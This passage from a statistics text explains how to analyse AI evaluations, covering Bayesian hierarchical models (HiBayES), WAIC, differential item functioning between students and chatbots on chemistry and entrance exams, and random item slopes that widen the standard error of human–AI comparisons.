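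Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) draws thousands of sets of parameter values from the posterior. Each draw starts from the previous one, and the algorithm visits regions in proportion to their posterior probability. Each draw contains a value for every parameter, so the draws preserve the relations between parameters. To get an interval for the difference between two reviewers, an analyst calculates the difference in every draw and takes the middle 95% of those differences.

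With enough draws, the result is as accurate as desired, but the analyst has to check that the algorithm has explored the whole posterior. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) recommends running four chains, each with 2,000 warm-up draws to discard and 2,000 to 4,000 draws to keep. The R̂ statistic, which compares variation between chains with variation within them, should be close to 1. The algorithm should also give almost no "divergences", which are warnings that it has failed to follow the shape of the posterior. Successive draws resemble each other, so the analyst also checks how many independent draws they are equivalent to. With 4,000 independent draws, the random error in a posterior mean is about 1/√4,000, or 1.6%, of the posterior standard deviation.

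### HiBayES

HiBayES is a framework and software package from the UK AI Security Institute for analysing AI evaluations with Bayesian GLMs. Its models follow the hierarchy of the data. In one example, each AI system has an average ability, its ability in each domain varies around that average, and its ability on each benchmark varies around its ability in that benchmark's domain.

The first example tests Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. Estimated accuracy was 47% in coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% in reasoning (83% to 85%). The second example compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on two benchmarks in each domain. GPT-4o did better on DS-1000, a coding benchmark (47% to 53%, against 34% to 40% for Claude), and on BoolQ, a reading test (80% to 83%, against 75% to 78%).

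With this much data, the Bayesian and conventional methods agree. The usual 95% interval for 47% of 1,257 questions is 44% to 50%, almost the same as the one Luettgau and colleagues report. They write that conventional standard errors are narrower than their intervals and could encourage overconfidence, but one standard error on either side of an estimate gives only about a 68% interval. Both systems also answered the same questions, but these two models have no item effects and so lose the precision of a paired comparison.

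The framework is mainly intended for expensive tests with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. The third example uses GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI agents, with only about ten attempts per task, but the whole dataset has 11,650 observations from four AI systems. More reasoning effort improved o3-mini's performance at all three levels of difficulty, but improved o1's only on easy and medium tasks. The example shows that partial pooling can combine many small groups, but it does not test whether the method is reliable when the whole evaluation has fewer than 20 observations.

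The priors would matter a great deal in such a small evaluation. In the first two examples, the standard deviation between domains has a half-normal prior with a scale of 0.1, which puts 95% of the probability below 0.2. The hundreds or thousands of answers per benchmark in those examples outweigh this prior, but ten answers from each of a few benchmarks might not. If they didn't, the estimates would all be close to the average, as in the earlier example with a standard deviation of 0.1.

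The proposed rule for comparing systems is also risky with little data. Two systems count as equivalent if one 95% interval lies entirely inside the other. If one system gets 6 of 10 questions right and another gets 70 of 100, their intervals under a uniform prior are 31% to 83% and 60% to 78%. They would count as equivalent even though the first system could be 30 points worse. Showing equivalence requires a margin and the posterior of the difference, as in the Bayesian analysis of AI explanations described earlier.

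### Comparing models by predictive fit

HiBayES compares statistical models using the widely applicable information criterion (WAIC), a Bayesian counterpart of AIC. For each observation, the software calculates the probability the model gave the observed outcome in every posterior draw. It takes the logarithm of the average probability and subtracts a penalty, the variance of the log-probabilities across draws. If three draws gave an outcome probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, its contribution would be ln 0.7 − 0.021 = −0.378. The sum over all observations estimates how well the model would predict new data. A random shift adds less to the WAIC penalty if partial pooling restricts it, whereas AIC counts every parameter fully.

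On the GAIA data, agents usually succeeded at a task every time or failed every time. Luettgau and colleagues compared an ordinary GLM with a beta-binomial one, in which each combination of system, task and reasoning effort has its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution. The beta-binomial model accounts for the same kind of variation as the `(1 | model:sentence)` term missing from the grammaticality studies. It had the best WAIC, which supports including such a term when systems attempt the same task repeatedly.

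They also cite this comparison as evidence that reasoning effort matters, because the best model included effort and the null model did not. But the null model was also an ordinary binomial model, so the two differed in more than reasoning effort. A beta-binomial model without effort would be the right comparison. The estimated effects for o3-mini, whose intervals exclude zero, are better evidence.

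An analyst also has to decide what counts as new data. WAIC calculated from attempts at known tasks estimates how well a model would predict further attempts at those tasks. To estimate how well the model would predict performance on new tasks, the analyst can leave out whole tasks, fit the model to the rest and predict the missing ones. In the reviewer study, the analyst would leave out whole papers.

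## Test questions that are harder for humans or for chatbots

A model with one random intercept per item assumes that the gap in log-odds between people and AI systems is the same on every question. NIST found that question writers' difficulty labels poorly matched language models' results, which is one reason to doubt this assumption. Test designers have long had methods for finding questions where the gap between two groups differs from the gap on other questions, and in 2026 researchers used them to compare students with chatbots.

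### Differential item functioning

The study of translated benchmarks tested for differential item functioning (DIF) between languages. The term more often refers to groups of respondents. An item shows DIF if people with the same overall ability have different chances of answering it correctly depending on their group. For example, a mathematics question in difficult English puts second-language speakers at a disadvantage against native speakers who are equally good at mathematics. A difference in raw accuracy is not enough to show DIF, because one group may be better at the subject. According to *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (2018), Scheuneman introduced this idea in 1979, and the score on the test itself is often the best available measure of ability.

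Test designers normally use DIF to look for unfair questions. *Gender Fairness within the Force Concept Inventory* (2017) examined a 30-question physics test and found large DIF between men and women on eight questions, six favouring men and two favouring women. Seven more showed small to moderate DIF.

The invented example below shows one question from a longer test. It groups respondents by their rest score, which is their score on all the other questions.

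| Rest score | People right | Chatbots right | Odds ratio, people to chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 150 of 300 (50%) | 5 of 20 (25%) | 3.0 |
| High | 90 of 100 (90%) | 60 of 80 (75%) | 3.0 |
| All | 240 of 400 (60%) | 65 of 100 (65%) | 0.8 |

Chatbots have higher raw accuracy than people only because most chatbots are in the high-scoring group. Among respondents of equal ability, a person's odds of answering correctly are three times a chatbot's.

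The *Mantel–Haenszel* method combines the groups into one odds ratio, α. For each group, it multiplies the number of people who were right by the number of chatbots that were wrong and divides by the group's size. It does the same for people who were wrong and chatbots that were right, then divides the first total by the second:

α = (150 × 15/320 + 90 × 20/180)/(150 × 5/320 + 10 × 60/180) = 17.03/5.68 = 3.0.

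By a common convention, an α between 1/1.5 and 1.5 is negligible, and one above 2 or below 1/2 is large.

The method can miss DIF that changes direction between score groups. If 15 of the 20 low-scoring chatbots had answered correctly instead of five, chatbots would have done better than humans in the low group and worse in the high group. The two effects would nearly cancel, giving an α of 1.2, which indicates negligible DIF.

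Logistic regression can detect both patterns:

logit P(correct) = β0 + β1·rest score + β2·group + β3·(rest score × group)

Group is 0 for people and 1 for chatbots. β2 measures *uniform* DIF, which is the same at every level of ability, and β3 measures *non-uniform* DIF, which varies with ability. With the rest score coded as 0 for low and 1 for high, the original table gives β2 = −ln 3 = −1.10 and β3 = 0. The analyst first fits a model with only the rest score, then adds the group and then the interaction, and tests each addition with a likelihood-ratio test.

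### Students and chatbots on two exams

In *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues (2026) applied both methods to two multiple-choice tests: a chemistry test that prepares students for a high-school leaving exam, and the quantitative section of a university entrance exam. Both tests included images and formulas.

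The researchers tested an older and a newer chatbot from each of three companies: GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 from OpenAI, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro from Google, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 4.5 Sonnet from Anthropic. They gave each chatbot the whole test as a PDF in 20 separate sessions, producing 120 answer sheets per test. They counted skipped questions as wrong and then sampled the data to get about ten people for every chatbot answer sheet.

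For a question to be classified as showing DIF, the Mantel–Haenszel result had to be significant and at least moderate in size. Logistic regression had to give a significant result and improve McFadden's R² by at least 0.035. McFadden's R² is the proportion by which a model brings the log-likelihood closer to zero, compared with an intercept-only model.

| | Chemistry test | Entrance exam |
|---|---|---|
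| Questions | 22 | 40 |
| People | 931 | over 4,800 |
| DIF by Mantel–Haenszel | 17 | 29 |
| DIF by logistic regression | 10 | 10 |
| – favouring chatbots | 4 | 6 |
| – favouring people | 6 | 4 |

The R² threshold explains much of the difference between the methods. In the invented example, the odds ratio of 3 counts as large DIF, but R² increases by only 0.018, so logistic regression would not flag the question. The increase is even smaller when chatbots make up a smaller share of respondents, as they did in the study.

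The Mantel–Haenszel method and logistic regression flagged the same 20 questions, but the published tables give opposite directions for all of them. The Mantel–Haenszel labels are probably reversed. On chemistry question 7, for example, students scored 97% and chatbots 67%, yet the Mantel–Haenszel table lists the question as favouring chatbots. Zeinfeld and colleagues suggest that controlling for ability can reverse a raw difference. The invented example shows that this can happen, but the two groups' overall chemistry scores (71% and 76%) were too similar to make it likely here.

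### The check for false positives

To estimate how often the methods produced false positives, the researchers replaced the chatbots with a random sample of 60 people and repeated the analysis 50 times. Any DIF in these runs had to be due to chance. Logistic regression flagged no questions on the entrance exam. In chemistry, most of its false positives came from three questions that poorly separated strong students from weak ones. Zeinfeld and colleagues therefore recommend using logistic regression only on questions whose scores have a correlation of at least 0.2 with the rest score. This rule removes one of the ten flagged chemistry questions.

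They also conclude that Mantel–Haenszel produces too many false positives, but their counts do not support this. It flagged about 3% of questions per run on each test, less than the 5% that the significance level allows, and logistic regression had a similar rate in chemistry.

A more serious limitation of the check is that the chatbot answer sheets came from only six systems, while the 60 people were independent of each other. The published chemistry percentages are all multiples of 1/96, which suggests 96 answer sheets, or 16 per chatbot. A fairer check would pick six students at random and count each one 16 times. On a question that half of all students get right, exactly three of the six would get it right only 31% of the time. The other 69% of the time, the group's score would be at least 17 percentage points away from 50%, and the difference would look significant. This is the worst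 case, because chatbots don't repeat their answers perfectly, but the p-values in the study are certainly too small. The flagged questions are better evidence about these six chatbots than about chatbots in general.

### What the questions had in common

Two chemistry experts examined the questions flagged by logistic regression. The published analysis describes eight of them.

| Question | Students | Chatbots | Main task |
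|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 56% | 86% | Identify the particles in dissolved table salt |
| 16 | 43% | 92% | Track concentration as a solution changes |
| 17 | 48% | 98% | Apply conservation of mass |
| 19 | 37% | 80% | Assign oxidation states |
| 6 | 92% | 48% | Interpret particle diagrams |
| 7 | 97% | 67% | Interpret particle diagrams |
| 14 | 83% | 46% | Calculate a mass from a gas volume |
| 15 | 78% | 36% | Compare gas volumes |

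The experts concluded that chatbots did well when they could apply a formal rule and avoid a common misconception. Many students think that table salt consists of atoms, for example, while the chatbots correctly distinguished atoms from ions. Students did better at reading diagrams that left out some of the particles and on questions that depended on careful reading. In question 15, for instance, the volumes "were measured under the same conditions", which implies that they are proportional to the amounts of gas.

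The explanation based on diagrams is plausible, but the one based on long calculations is weaker. The experts say question 14 was hard for chatbots because it has several steps, but question 16 also has several steps and chatbots did far better on it than students. The experts knew which group each question favoured before they explained why, and they did not compare the flagged questions with unflagged ones, some of which may also have diagrams or subtle wording.

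Zeinfeld and colleagues add that the newer chatbots may have seen some questions during training. Such questions would show DIF in favour of chatbots even if the subject matter was no easier for them.

### Answer probabilities and human difficulty

Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025), in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, looked for a similar mismatch in a much larger set of questions. They tested 18 open language models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 549 questions from US school tests in reading, history and economics, and on 504 reading questions for learners of English. All the questions had four answer options.

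The researchers recorded the probability that a model gave to each of the letters A to D, instead of collecting answers. They asked each question four times, with every option appearing once in each position, and averaged the results. Large models put nearly all their probability on one option, so the researchers spread the probabilities out until they matched the human answers as closely as possible. They made this adjustment on the same data they used for the comparison, so their results are a best case for the models.

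They then correlated the probability each model gave to the right answer with the percentage of people who got the question right. The correlations were highest for the easiest set of English-learner questions, where they ranged from 0.32 to 0.56 across the 18 models. At 0.56, the model's probabilities account for only 31% of the variance in human difficulty. Most other correlations were weaker. When the researchers replaced the percentage with the expected result of an average student, some correlations for fourth-grade history were significantly negative, so those models tended to be more confident in the right answer on questions that children found harder.

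Larger models did not resemble people more closely than smaller ones in these correlations, but the models resembled each other. The models were also bad at predicting which wrong answers people would choose. In one economics question, many students chose gross domestic product as a measure of inflation, but a small Qwen model gave that option almost no probability.

*RIDE* (2025) found a similarly weak relation in mathematics. It estimated the difficulty of 2,000 problems from the answers of 35 language models, and these estimates had a rank correlation of 0.34 with human difficulty ratings. The ratings are judgements rather than students' results, so some of the mismatch may come from the raters. The 22 chemistry questions avoid this problem because they have real student scores, and the correlation between students' and chatbots' accuracy across them is practically zero (−0.07).

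### A random slope for agent by item

A GLMM can include this mismatch by letting the gap between people and AI systems vary from item to item:

logit P(correct) = β0 + b_item + (β1 + s_item)·agent + w_unit

Here s_item is the difference between an item's gap and the average gap, β1. It has a mean of zero and a variance of τ². The R formula is

`accuracy ~ agent + (1 + agent | item) + (1 | unit)`

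With people coded as 0 and AI systems as 1, an item's shift is b for people and b + s for AI systems. If difficulty has the same standard deviation σ for both, and human and AI difficulty correlate at r, then

τ² = 2σ²(1 − r).

The table uses σ = 2. The last column is explained below.

| Correlation of human and AI difficulty (r) | Standard deviation of the gap (τ) | Standard error from 30 items |
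|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.89 | 0.16 |
| 0.72 | 1.5 | 0.27 |
| 0.34 | 2.3 | 0.42 |
| 0 | 2.8 | 0.52 |

The software also prints the correlation between b and s, which is not the correlation between human and AI difficulty. In the third row it would be about −0.38, which a reader could mistake for evidence that questions hard for people are easy for AI. If the random term is written as `(0 + human + ai | item)`, with a 0/1 variable for each group, the model is the same and the software prints r.

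For the chemistry test, the published scores imply that the gap in log-odds between humans and chatbots varies across questions with a standard deviation of about 2, after subtracting chance variation in the answers. Some of this variation must come from quirks of the six chatbots tested. An analyst with the individual answers could estimate that part separately by adding `(1 | unit:item)` to the model.

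A DIF analysis identifies which questions are unusually hard for one group, which helps a teacher write an exam that is hard for chatbots. The random slope measures how much the gap between humans and chatbots varies across questions, which a researcher needs to know to judge how certain the average gap is.

### The effect on the standard error

Suppose that very many people and AI systems answer the same I items. Their average gap is then β1 plus the average of the I values of s. An average of I independent values with variance τ² has variance τ²/I, so the squared standard error of the agent effect becomes approximately

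(standard error without the slope)² + τ²/I.

With τ = 1.5 and 30 items, the second term is 2.25/30 = 0.075, which alone gives a standard error of 0.27. Adding people, AI systems or runs cannot reduce this term.

A model without the slope omits this term and treats the average gap on these 30 questions as if it were the average gap on all similar ones. The table below shows the consequences for a study with 160 people, a standard deviation of 1.3 between units and no true average difference between the groups. The table leaves out the noise in individual answers.

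| AI systems | Standard error without the slope | Standard error with the slope | False positives without the slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 8% |
| 25 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 16% |
| 100 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 31% |

When a study tests only a few AI systems, differences between the systems account for most of the standard error of the agent effect, so the missing slope matters little. In the comprehension test with seven language models and 40 questions, a τ of 1.5 would raise that standard error only from 0.57 to 0.62. In the comparison of ChatGPT-4 with people on 40 sentences, the same τ would double the standard error, as would adding the missing random intercept for people.

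The formula can be checked against real data from a medical study. In *Item-Level Heterogeneous Treatment Effects of Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors (SSRIs) on Depression*, Gilbert, Hieronymus and colleagues (2024) analysed 24 antidepressant trials with 5,313 patients and a questionnaire covering 17 symptoms. Treatment corresponds to agent here, and symptoms correspond to questions. Without a random slope, the standard error of the treatment effect was 0.027. The estimated slope variance was 0.034, so the formula gives √(0.027² + 0.034/17) = 0.052, the same standard error as the model with the slope. The average benefit was still significant. In the study's simulations, when effects varied strongly between items, models without the slope gave standard errors about half the correct size.

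The extra term applies to generalised accuracy but not to benchmark accuracy. On the chemistry test, the chatbots' average lead is 5.0 percentage points. The standard error of this lead is 0.8 points for benchmark accuracy, if every answer is independent, but at least 6.6 points for generalised accuracy. A new chemistry test of the same kind could therefore easily favour students.

### When the gap changes direction

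The chatbots did better on 14 of the 22 chemistry questions and the students on the other eight. The average difference depends heavily on the mix of questions. If each of the eight questions that favoured students counted twice, the chatbots' 5.0-point lead would become a 4.2-point deficit.

Halpin and Gilbert (2024), in *Testing Whether Reported Treatment Effects are Unduly Dependent on the Specific Outcome Measure Used*, separate two possible sources of an average difference in educational trials. A teaching programme may improve the ability that a test measures, an effect they call impact, or it may help only with particular questions, for example because those questions appeared in the course materials. Only impact carries over to other tests of the same ability.

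Halpin and Gilbert's test compares the ordinary average with an estimate that gives little weight to unusual questions. Suppose that AI systems are behind by 0.5 on eight questions and ahead by 3 on two. The average gap is +0.2, but the gap on most questions is −0.5. A large difference between the two estimates suggests that a few questions determine the result. Halpin and Gilbert prove that the second estimate is reliable in large samples if fewer than half of the questions have a gap that differs from the one the rest share.

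That condition is harder to meet when comparing people with chatbots. In chemistry, logistic regression flagged 10 of the 22 questions and Mantel–Haenszel flagged 17. If half of the questions favour one group and the rest favour the other by the same amount, there is no majority to show the real difference in ability. An analyst who treats the first half as neutral will conclude that the group it favours is more able and that the second half is biased against that group. Treating the second half as neutral gives the opposite result. DIF analysis has the same weakness because the rest score includes other questions that may favour one group.

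The average can still be meaningful if the mix of questions is meaningful. A licensing exam, for example, has a syllabus that fixes how many questions cover each topic, and a candidate passes or fails on the total. For that purpose, a chatbot that is excellent at half of the exam and poor at the other half is equivalent to one that is mediocre throughout. The average is much less useful for finding out whether a chatbot can read diagrams, or for claiming that AI is better or worse than humans at chemistry as a single ability.

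Researchers should therefore report τ and the range of gaps as well as the average. On the chemistry test, for example, chatbots were ahead by 5 points on average (standard error at least 6.6), but the gap ranged from 50 points in their favour to 44 points against them. A prediction interval for the gap on a new question, β1 ± 1.96 × √(τ² + standard error²), gives similar information on the log-odds scale. With β1 = −0.5, τ = 1.5 and a standard error of 0.39, the interval runs from −3.5 to 2.5, and AI systems would do better than people on about 37% of questions. In the antidepressant trials, the same calculation gave an interval from −0.58 to 0.17, so the drugs could make some untested symptoms worse despite their average benefit.

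If researchers can say in advance why the gap should vary, they can test the explanation by adding a property of the questions to the model:

`accuracy ~ agent * diagram + (1 + agent | item) + (1 | unit)`

The interaction shows whether AI systems do relatively worse on questions with diagrams, and the remaining slope variance shows how much of the mismatch is unexplained. In the antidepressant trials, distinguishing six core symptoms of depression from the other 11 halved the slope variance, from 0.034 to 0.017. The chemistry experts' explanations would be good candidates for such a test, if it used new questions.
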